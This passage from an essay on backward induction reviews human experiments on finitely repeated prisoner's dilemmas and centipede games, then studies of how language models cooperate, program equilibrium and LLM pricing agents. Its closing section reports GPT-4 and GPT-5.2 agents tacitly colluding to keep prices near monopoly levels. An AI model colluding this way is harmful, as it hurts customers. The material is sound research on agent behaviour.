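| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% | 5.3 → 5.3 |

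The important comparison is between the two middle rows, which show a four-round game and an eight-round game. Backward induction takes twice as many steps in the eight-round game, but cooperating becomes worthwhile at the same minimum probability that the other player uses a trigger strategy. If people cooperated in long games because they could not reason back through that many rounds, they should cooperate more in the eight-round game. Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in round 1 cooperation. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable.

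The disagreement about learning arose because players learn two things at once. At first, many switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most adopt a *threshold strategy*, which means cooperating until a chosen round unless somebody defects first, and then defecting in every remaining round. They also learn to choose an earlier round. In the new experiment, the share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 60% in the first game to 85% in the last. As players stop switching back and forth, many early defections disappear, so the average first defection can come later even while the chosen thresholds move earlier.

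In the easy eight-round game, the first defection among pairs who cooperated in round 1 came earlier as players gained experience. The most common round for it became about one round earlier with every ten games played. Players therefore learned in the direction that backward induction predicts, but at the end they still cooperated in round 1 nearly 90% of the time.

Embrey and colleagues estimated how each participant learned and used the results to simulate much longer experiments. After 1,000 games of the easy eight-round version, more than 80% of simulated players still cooperated in round 1, although cooperation was slowly declining. In the other three versions, round 1 cooperation soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative players made unravelling only slightly faster. Changing the payoffs had a larger effect, and when simulated players from the easy eight-round game received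 the difficult payoffs instead, cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games.

### People who never defect first

Laboratory sessions are too short to check such forecasts, so Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* online over 20 consecutive weekdays. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 94 completed the study. Each day, participants played up to 20 ten-round games with randomly chosen partners. Players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 points and the cooperator got 1. Those who finished the study earned $107 on average, including a $20 bonus.

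During the first week, players gradually defected earlier, as usual. After day 7, Mao and colleagues found no significant day-to-day change in when the first defection occurred. About 60% of the players had moved from full cooperation to defecting in one of the last few rounds, and after that first week they first defected in round 8.2 on average. The other 36 players, nearly 40%, hardly ever defected first. In at least 80% of their games after the first week, they were willing to cooperate to the end if their partner did. They earned clearly less than the others from the second day on.

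With these payoffs, such a minority can stop the unravelling. Suppose 40% of opponents never defect first and the other 60% plan to defect from round 10. Defecting from round 9 then earns 50 points on average, compared with 49.6 for waiting until round 10. If the 60% defect from round 8 instead, defecting from round 7 and waiting until round 10 earn the same. If they defect from round 7, waiting until round 10 earns 44.8 points, compared with 44 for defecting from round 6, because waiting loses a little against the 60% but gains a lot against the 40%.

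In simulations by Mao and colleagues, players who learned from experience kept cooperating in most rounds for at least 4,000 games when 40% of the population never defected first. With no such cooperators, defection spread back to round 1 within 400 games. The share of these cooperators needed to sustain cooperation was about 10%.

This is the closest experimental counterpart to the reputation models, in which some people really are conditional cooperators and everyone else benefits from their presence. At least over a month, it also answers the objection that opportunists would drive reciprocators out. People did not abandon a strategy just because it earned less. In the exit survey, some mentioned fairness or their partner's welfare, while others thought cooperation was in their own long-term interest.

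The 40% figure may not apply elsewhere. The participants could have worked out that they were meeting the same people repeatedly, and they cooperated unusually often from the first day, with a rate above 80% in round 1. The stakes were also tiny, since defecting against a cooperator in the last round gained 2 points, worth about a cent.

### How much money people will leave behind

Some evidence supports Radner's approach, as the tiny stakes might suggest. Embrey and colleagues estimated that many players in the easy eight-round game used thresholds that were too late but lost very little by it. In the difficult eight-round game, where unravelling was much faster, the choice of strategy affected earnings more.

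Friedman and Oprea also used ε-equilibrium to explain their results. According to Embrey and colleagues, the pair compared eight-round games with a version in which players could change their action at any moment, and cooperation was much higher in the continuous version. When players can respond almost immediately, the first to defect has very little time to profit, so even a small tolerance for losses is enough to sustain cooperation.

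But players did act on some small gains. In the last round of the easy game, defecting added 12 points against a cooperator and 17 against a defector, worth around four to eight cents. In the later games, players defected in that round 97% of the time. Under Radner's original version, which averages the gain over the whole game, they could have ignored it. His other version, which averages over the remaining rounds, fits better because it requires defection near the end.

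Neither version explains why anyone would cooperate in the last round. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, people played two ten-round games, and 27% cooperated in the last round of the second. The simplest explanation is that some people prefer to return cooperation. A low rate in the last round does not show that such people are rare, because many of them will already have stopped cooperating after another player defected.

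### Passing in the centipede game

Rita and Bruce's game comes from McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment. Each participant played ten games against ten different opponents. A first mover who took the 40 cents at the start of every game would have earned $7 for the evening, including a $3 fee. One participant earned $75, though some sessions used larger sums.

Backward induction predicts that every game will end at the first turn. According to the educational website EconPort, only 7% of four-turn games, 1% of six-turn games and 15% of four-turn games with higher payoffs ended there. The prediction was slightly more accurate with higher payoffs, but it still failed in most games. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the experiment and then varied the game, and reports that play moved somewhat faster towards stopping at the first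 turn.

Most participants learned to take the money earlier as they gained experience, but a few passed at every opportunity. Their behavior inspired McKelvey and Palfrey's altruist model, which correctly predicts that people will pass at first and become more likely to take the money as the pot grows.

But the simplest version of that model cannot produce a first-turn stopping rate of 7%, because a selfish Rita either always passes or takes the money at least six times in seven. To produce that rate, the model needs an addition such as mistakes or differences in what players believe. EconPort lists mistakes as a second explanation, including players trying out different strategies or pressing the wrong key.

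### A game with nothing to gain by passing

*An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey, 1996) kept the total amount of money fixed to separate altruism from mistakes. Passing then cannot make both players better off, and stopping at once is also the fair outcome. A player guided by altruism, fairness or backward induction would therefore stop at once, but people frequently passed.

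The best-fitting model was *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players sometimes fail to choose their best reply and expect others to fail too. In the usual form of the model, players are more likely to make a mistake when it lowers their payoff less, as Rosenthal assumed in 1981.

Rita and Bruce's game shows how this can overturn the induction, even though equally likely slips at every turn did not. Suppose Bruce passes by mistake one time in ten at turn 4, where it costs him $1.60. Passing at turn 3 then costs Rita only 24 cents on average, so she might do it more often, say one time in three. At turn 2, Bruce can take 80 cents, but passing is worth $1.28 to him on average, so he should pass. Rita should therefore pass at turn 1.

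Mistakes can also lead players to pass when the pot is fixed. Whatever one player loses by passing too long goes to the other, so a player may continue in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. Fey and colleagues found that the model could account for all the main features of their data. A small chance of an altruist is still a natural explanation for passing when the pot grows, but it cannot fully explain a pattern that persists when the pot stays the same.

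### Two experiments with chess players

Chess players are used to reasoning backward from future positions, so one might expect them to stop at the first turn. In a 2009 study by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 69% did so when they knew their opponent was another chess player. All 26 Grandmasters who had the chance to stop at the first turn did. Chess players stopped less often when they faced students.

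Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, found almost the opposite. They recruited 206 players at two American tournaments for a six-turn game with ten times Rita and Bruce's payoffs. The first player could stop immediately, taking $4 and leaving $1. If neither player stopped, they received $256 and $64. Only 3.9% of games ended at the first turn, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first stopped there.

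The same people also played a game that tests backward induction more directly. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99. The same reasoning makes 80, 70 and every lower multiple of ten a winning total, so the second player can always win. This strategy works regardless of the opponent's beliefs or generosity. Nearly 60% of the chess players found the solution, yet none of them stopped at the first turn of the centipede game.

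Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is a poor test of whether people can reason backward. That seems right, because a player can understand the induction perfectly and still expect enough cooperation to justify passing. As in Rita and Bruce's game, the first player should pass if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the second will pass too.

The same calculation may help explain why the two studies disagree. Players should stop immediately if they expect others to do so, and pass if they expect others to pass, so small differences in expectations can produce very different results among equally skilled people. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they faced another chess player. Levitt and colleagues did not identify the opponents, although participants probably assumed their opponents were chess players too. This difference may have mattered, but it seems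 slight for a gap between 69% and 3.9%, and the conflict remains unresolved.

### Asking players what they expect

Some later experiments asked players directly about their beliefs. In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (2015), Yun Wang asked 120 students about theirs in a three-turn game. One version had a growing total payoff and the other a fixed one. The first mover predicted the second mover's choice. The second mover estimated how likely the first mover was to hold each combination of plan and prediction, then did so again after learning that the first mover had continued.

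Most players chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs. They did so more often when the players' total payoff was fixed. This suggests that some people continue in the ordinary centipede game, where the total grows, because they want the larger total, even if they expect to earn less themselves. Second movers also became more confident over time that first movers were rational and would stop at once, but only when the total was fixed.

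The second estimates are relevant to the dispute between Aumann and his critics. Under strong belief in rationality, a second mover who sees the first mover continue should conclude that the first mover expects her to continue too. Few second movers were certain of this. Yun Wang's test is strict, because a player who was 95% sure would fail it, but it gives little support to the idea that people remain certain of one another's rationality after a surprise.

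In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) found that people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma generally predicted their partner's moves accurately, and that the strategies they chose made sense given their beliefs. An earlier version of the paper reports that their main error in games with a known end was being slightly too optimistic about cooperation in the late rounds. Aoyagi and colleagues also report that people tended to overestimate how many others used the same strategy as they did, and to underestimate how many used less cooperative ones.

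This makes it hard to attribute early cooperation simply to a failure to think ahead. People cooperate because they expect others to cooperate, and they are mostly right. The reputation model accounts for this and for the defection near the end, but it is less accurate about how players reason. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, people kept cooperating with opponents who had lost any reputation for playing tit-for-tat, and they seemed to need only a guess about when the opponent would defect.

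## What language models do in finitely repeated games

Experimenters who study people have to estimate which behavioural types are present and what players expect of one another. Experimenters have more control over language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to text they receive. An experimenter can state the exact number of rounds before every move, choose an opponent that follows a fixed rule, and run the same game many times.

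*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the largest of the experiments discussed here, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, and most of those are prisoner's dilemmas or games about paying into a common fund. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The prompt lists all earlier moves and gives the current round and the total, such as round 7 of 10. Neutral letters stand for the two choices so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" do not influence the answer.

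### Ten rounds with the end announced

Affonso reports how often selected models cooperated in each round of the ten-round games:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 64.4% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
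| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 32.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperate about 57% of the time in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperates more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperates at most 2.7% of the time in any round.

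The developer does not determine the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 almost stops cooperating in round 10, much like Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperates about half as often in round 10 as in round 9. The samples for the larger models are small. Opus 4.6 cooperates in the last round in 41 of 72 games, and Gemini 3 Pro in none of 61.

Opus 4.6's 57% cooperation rate in round 10 may reflect how its opponents played rather than near-random choice. Like Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it played only against scripted opponents. Some scripts always cooperate, some return cooperation, and others defect or choose at random. From round 2 onward, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If it kept to those rates in round 10, a 57% overall rate would mean that about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. It may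 therefore have returned cooperation almost every time, even in the last round. Affonso's round-by-round figures combine all opponents, so they cannot confirm this.

They also combine different games. In one, the commons dilemma, all players get nothing if together they take too much of a shared resource. Universal defection is not the equilibrium in that game, so cooperation in the last round does not necessarily contradict backward induction.

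### Reputation, or a habit of defecting at the end?

Affonso interprets Gemini 3 Pro's late defection as the reputation-building that Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson described in 1982, in which a rational player imitates tit-for-tat until near the end.

The timing of Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation does not quite fit the 1982 model. In that model, the opponent is certainly rational and will defect in round 10 whatever happened in round 9. A player who cooperated only to build a reputation would therefore defect in round 9 too. But Gemini 3 Pro cooperated as often in round 9 as in round 8.

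In the basic game, waiting until round 10 to defect is worthwhile if there is at least a one in three chance that the opponent returns cooperation. Cooperating in round 9 earns 1 or 2 points less than defecting, but against such an opponent it makes a gain of 4 possible in round 10. Many of Affonso's scripts did return cooperation, so Gemini 3 Pro's strategy was close to the best reply to them. A player can find that reply just by expecting others to return cooperation and noticing that nobody can respond after round 10, without thinking about what an opponent believes.

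An even simpler rule, returning cooperation until the prompt announces the final round and then defecting, would produce the same pattern. Affonso's analysis of the models' written reasoning does not rule this out. The Gemini 3 models often mention trust and reputation through round 9, then turn to strategy and defection in round 10, but both explanations predict some such change. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a private plan before each move, and they caution that such text may not reflect the process that produces the choice.

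To separate the explanations, experimenters could keep the announced end at round 10 but change the value of a reputation. For example, they could bring in a new opponent each round who knows nothing of earlier moves. A model that cooperates only to protect its reputation should then defect from the start, whereas a model with a habit of defecting at the announced end would still cooperate in the first nine rounds. Or they could bring the same opponent back for another ten rounds, remembering all of the first ten. Concern for reputation would then favour cooperation in round 10, but the habit would still lead to defection.

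Experimenters could also repeat Andreoni and Miller's test by telling a model how likely its opponent is to be a tit-for-tat program. If the model reasons strategically, lowering that chance from 50% to 0.1% should make it defect earlier.

A chain-store game would be another useful test, because the store builds its reputation by fighting entrants. If a model fought early entrants and accepted the last one, a general tendency to cooperate could not explain its behaviour. None of Affonso's 38 games has this structure.

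### Why cooperate when nobody can respond?

Affonso suggests that the Opus models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", valuable for its own sake. Their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso acknowledges that these models may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation.

That alternative could explain cooperation in the early rounds, but defecting in round 10 requires no induction. A model that cooperates in that round may have failed to account for the higher payoff from defecting, or for the game ending. It may also be copying the opponent's last move by default, or favour mutual cooperation even when defection earns more points.

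Experimenters could help identify mistakes by asking the model, before the last move, which choice earns more points and whether the opponent will be able to respond. If it answers correctly and still cooperates, it probably isn't doing so because of a misunderstanding. They could then tell it that an opponent who has cooperated for nine rounds is certain to defect in the tenth. A model that copies the opponent's last move would still cooperate, while one that values mutual cooperation would have no reason to.

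Varying the gain from defecting against a cooperator would provide further evidence. Affonso's four prisoner's dilemmas already vary it from 1 to 4 points. If a model trades off its own points against a preference for mutual cooperation, it should cooperate less often as this gain rises. But the Opus models played each game only once against each script, which is too few games to measure such a trend reliably. Affonso also planned versions with different stated goals but did not run them at scale, so it is unclear whether the Opus models would cooperate in round 10 if instructed to care only about their own points.

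Experimenters could test backward reasoning without cooperation by using the race to 100, a game that Levitt and colleagues gave to chess players. The centipede game involves both, but it would show how far from the end a model begins to stop. Affonso included versions with six and ten decisions. The published results combine these with number-guessing games in a single score for strategic depth, so they do not show how often a model stopped at the first turn.

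Other experiments give reason to doubt that last-round cooperation reflects a fixed preference. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, let pairs of agents exchange messages in ten-round games with a known end. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, and the prompt described each as either cooperative or selfish.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mixed pairs of GPT-4o agents cooperated 53% of the time in the last round when their messages were ordinary sentences, but only 19% of the time when they were strings of numbers. Selfish pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents showed the opposite pattern, cooperating 18% of the time with sentences and 96% with numbers.

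In one-round prisoner's dilemmas, cooperative pairs of Mistral Large agents cooperated 95% of the time, but only 59% when the experimenters inserted random numbers as messages. Random numbers change neither the payoffs nor the opponent, so they should not affect a settled preference.

The prompts limit what the ten-round games can show. The instruction to write sentences also included requests to treat the scenario as real and to be convincing, so the form of the messages was not the only difference. Also, only the penalty from the final round counted, so defecting in earlier rounds brought no immediate gain. These games therefore cannot be used to test whether defection spreads backward from the end.

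Claude Opus 4.6 also behaves very differently from one game to another. Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents announce their moves in advance and then play for ten rounds. Groups of only Opus 4.6 agents never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. They broke 61.9% of their announcements in a game where one member has to give up some reward or everyone loses. Keeping announcements is not the same as cooperating, but this difference makes it less plausible that a single value governs the model's behaviour in every game.

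### Fixed endings and uncertain ones

If models cooperate less because they reason back from a known last round, making the ending uncertain should change what they do. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested this with six models. In some prompts, the game had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. In others, it continued after each round with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same average lengths. Each player got 65 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected, while a lone defector got 100 and a lone cooperator got 10.

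| Model | One fixed round | Continues with probability 0 | Four fixed rounds | Continues with probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

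The first two columns describe the same game, since a game that continues with probability 0 ends after one round. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time under one description and always under the other. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models may be responding to the mention of possible future rounds even when there won't be any.

The expected length of the game had little effect on average. Across all six models, the cooperation rate was 38.4% with a continuation probability of 0.5 and 37.8% with 0.75. In the human experiment that Zheng and colleagues copied, cooperation rose clearly with the continuation probability.

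The two models that almost always defected, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had been trained to reason at length before answering. They defected more than 95% of the time even when the continuation probability was 0.75, where there is no known last round from which to start backward induction. A simple tendency to defect would explain their choices both there and in the fixed games without any induction. Defecting against a cooperator in the game with no known last round gains 35 once, but against a trigger strategy it loses 30 in every later round, so cooperation can be an equilibrium when the continuation probability is above about 0.54. Constant defection is an equilibrium too, so the two models were not making an obvious mistake.

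### A last round that nobody announced

A model can account for a game's length only if the prompt reveals it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) overlooked this in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* and documented the mistake in a corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and exchange messages before each move. The first version of their paper described a game with a random length and a commonly known maximum of 15 rounds. Backward induction from round 15 predicts constant defection in that game, so they treated the models' sustained cooperation as a departure from equilibrium. But every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt gave only the number of the current round, so a model in round 15 could not know that it was the last. They withdrew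 the comparison because the models were not playing the game for which backward induction predicts constant defection.

The audit also found an error in the recorded moves. A reply could contain at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). In 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, used up this allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as defection. The first version had credited the model with "strategic defection timing", a claim that Pechon-Elkins and Chun have since retracted.

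With the empty replies excluded, the models cooperated 94.5% of the time in the first two rounds and 89.5% of the time in rounds 11 to 15. These figures combine GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the few usable replies from Kimi K2 Thinking. Cooperation did not collapse near the end the way Affonso found it did in Gemini 3 Pro, which was not among these models.

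GPT-5 Mini appears in both experiments, which allows a rough comparison. It made nearly a fifth of the usable moves in the experiment that left the ending unstated. Even if it made every defection there, the high overall cooperation rate means it cooperated at least 40% of the time. In Affonso's games, where the end was known, it cooperated only 6.3% of the time. Different opponents, the exchange of messages and the wider range of games in Affonso's experiment could account for some of this gap, but the unstated ending is also an obvious possible explanation.

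The same uncertainty affects *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), which compared games of 50 rounds with games that had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Singh and colleagues say both players knew the fixed length, but the part of the prompt they quote does not mention it. They also do not name the models or report separate results for the two kinds of ending, so their experiment cannot show whether knowing the last round made a difference.

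### Changes between versions

Cooperation can change sharply from one version of a model to the next. In Affonso's experiment, the average cooperation rate over all rounds fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3.

Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller kind of model that cooperated 1.5% of the time. Between the two Mini models, the fall is eightfold. Among OpenAI's larger models, cooperation fell from 53.7% with GPT-4.1 to 23.0% with GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% with GPT-5.4. Cooperation had risen across Google's earlier models, but it fell from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

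Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable because the two groups faced different opponents. The small models also played one another, and some of them almost always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time overall and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, but Haiku's opponents had cooperated in only half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72% for Opus's opponents. After an opponent had cooperated, the gap was narrower, with Haiku cooperating 68.5% of the time and Opus 92.8%.

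Behaviour in the last round can also change between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32.2% of the time in round 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.9%, although their averages over the whole game differed by less than two points. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were all available by April 2026. Their results are a poor guide to how later models would play, because neighbouring versions can differ this much.

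## What models of exact rationality can say about interacting AI agents

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or company, for instance by placing orders or setting prices, and it will often have to deal with other agents. One reason to keep modelling AI agents as exactly rational is that the next release may overturn any measurement of their behaviour, which makes such measurements an awkward basis for a theory. There are at least three defensible ways to use models of rational players to study these interactions.

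One option is to treat exact rationality as the limit that agents are approaching. More capable agents make fewer mistakes, and owners replace agents that earn less than they could. In Affonso's experiment, models from different developers played similarly in games of coordination and strategic depth, although they differed greatly in how much they cooperated. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1. The agents came within 5% of the best price for a monopolist, and within 5% of the equilibrium price for sellers who compete only once. The exact solution of a game also stays the same as models improve, while a theory fitted to how current models play would need constant revision.

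Others would treat trained dispositions as behavioural types and measure them. Reputation models usually assume that such types are rare, but they may be common among AI agents, because one trained model can run in millions of copies. Developers may also want such types. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest changing training data to make agents less vengeful and less inclined to see every interaction as a contest. If a tenth of the agents in a market return cooperation even in the last round, a modeller who leaves them out ignores behaviour that others can observe and exploit.

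A more modest position is that the models identify agents' incentives but do not predict how they will play. An agent has an incentive to defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma even if it never does, and a designer can respond by changing the payoffs or how the game ends. Keppo and colleagues similarly use equilibrium theory to decide which differences between agents are worth testing, without claiming that the agents compute equilibria.

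### Why fewer mistakes need not mean less cooperation

The argument from capability conflates choosing well with having common knowledge of rationality. Better reasoning alone can improve an agent's choices given its beliefs about its opponent. But common knowledge of rationality also depends on what the opponent is like and what it believes, which an agent cannot work out by reasoning about the payoffs.

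In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma where one agent moves first in each round, that agent begins by cooperating if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 59,049 chance that the other always returns cooperation. A fully rational opponent then does best to return the cooperation until near the end. A more capable agent should be better at spotting this opportunity. As agents make fewer mistakes, their play therefore gets closer to the exact solution of the game they believe they are in, and that solution may involve a lot of cooperation.

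Unusual types may persist as AI models improve, because a highly capable model can still have a trained preference for cooperation. Even if all such models disappeared, the agents would have to know that they had for the predictions of exact rationality to hold. Hammond and colleagues make a related point about bargaining, where greater capability may not prevent negotiations from failing because each side has reason to hide what it would accept.

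### When an agent meets its own copy

Because software is easy to copy, an agent may often face another that runs on the same model. A rational agent that knows this can infer that its opponent is rational, that the opponent has made the same inference, and so on. This reduces doubt about the opponent's type, which seems to favour backward induction.

But copying also casts doubt on a step in the induction. The usual argument for defecting in the last round holds the opponent's move fixed. An agent facing its copy may instead reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, giving them 2 each if they cooperate and 0 each if they defect. This reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality* in 1983, leads to cooperation even in a game played once. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound, since one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

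In practice, two copies may work for different owners who give them different instructions and information. Each agent then knows which model it faces but not what the other owner has asked it to do, so some of the doubt returns.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose each player submits a program to choose its move, and each program can read the other's code. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player gains by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can be such an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

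*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's example, a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 0. Its weakness is that it defects even when the other program differs only by an extra space.

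A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, one can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. A short enough proof of it would make it true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate.

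Readable code thus makes cooperation easier even though it removes doubt about the opponent. In the reputation models, removing all doubt restores defection, because a rational player can still defect at the end. A player who can no longer change their program lacks that freedom, as do Neyman's players, who choose their machines before the game. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minmax payoff, so the theory alone does not determine the outcome.

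Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged in simulated populations where successful programs became more common.

Real agents are harder to predict. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct up to 88% of the time, and models were less accurate when a strategy involved chance. Even an error rate of 12% leaves far more doubt than 1 in 59,049.

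A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are even harder to interpret as a strategy. But anyone who has the weights can run the model repeatedly before playing against it. If it never cooperates in the last round of 100 test games, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 in 59,049 would take about 177,000 games with no last-round cooperation, all run with the instructions the model will have in the real game. Testing a model with published weights can therefore greatly reduce doubt about how it will play, without coming near the certainty that backward induction requires.

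### Names and updates

Knowing the name of the opponent's model also helps, provided the name is correct. An agent known to play tit-for-tat can expect cooperation until the last round, so its owner benefits when opponents recognize it. The owner of a less cooperative agent then has a reason to pretend to run the same model. Hammond and colleagues warn that people who deploy agents might misstate which kind they use. Unless someone can check these claims, agents are again uncertain about what kind of opponent they face.

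They also discuss giving each agent a unique identifier so that others can look up its record. This could reduce doubt about the agent's type. It would also change the game, because an agent that defects in the last round with one partner could lose the next partner's trust.

Model updates increase doubt about how an agent will behave. Affonso imagines a company that upgrades its procurement agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and expects it to behave as before. But GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less in the experiment, so suppliers who had learned to trust the company's agent would be relying on the record of a different model. Standard reputation models assume that a player's type never changes, so one defection that reveals the type can end trust for good. If an update may arrive during the game, a player's past behavior, good or bad, is weaker evidence of what it will do next.

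### Sellers that keep prices high

Cooperation between competing sellers harms their customers, so a model that wrongly rules it out can make a market look safer than it is. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent could see both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents were instructed to maximize long-run profit, nothing in their instructions suggested colluding, and they could communicate only through their prices.

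If the sellers competed only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. With a known end and common knowledge of rationality, backward induction predicts 1.47 in every period. The agents consistently ended up charging more. When the instructions pointed out that lower prices usually sell more, they charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 periods. When the instructions stressed profit instead, prices were higher and profits were close to the monopoly level. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the version that stressed profit with the much more capable GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

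To find out why, they returned to early periods of completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and the cost of production. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by a similar amount. Concern about retaliation therefore seems to be part of the explanation, as in the theory of repeated games.

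These results don't refute backward induction, because the agents' instructions left out that the market would close after 300 periods. Applying the finite model here would repeat the mistake that Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected in their own work. The results also don't show whether announcing the end would lower prices. High prices might last even with an announced end, since firms in Radner's model can sustain a cartel in a long enough market if they ignore small gains.

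In the pricing experiments, incentives mostly predicted the direction of a change. Keppo and colleagues told some agents to maximize long-term profits and others to maximize only short-term profits. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, a patient and a short-sighted one charged 10% more, and two short-sighted ones charged almost exactly the competitive price. When one of two patient agents had less data about its rival's past prices, the increase was 7%. These results fit the theory. But adding a third patient agent raised prices to 36% above the competitive level, although collusion should be harder with more sellers. Prices fell only with four or five agents, to 11% and 3% above that level.

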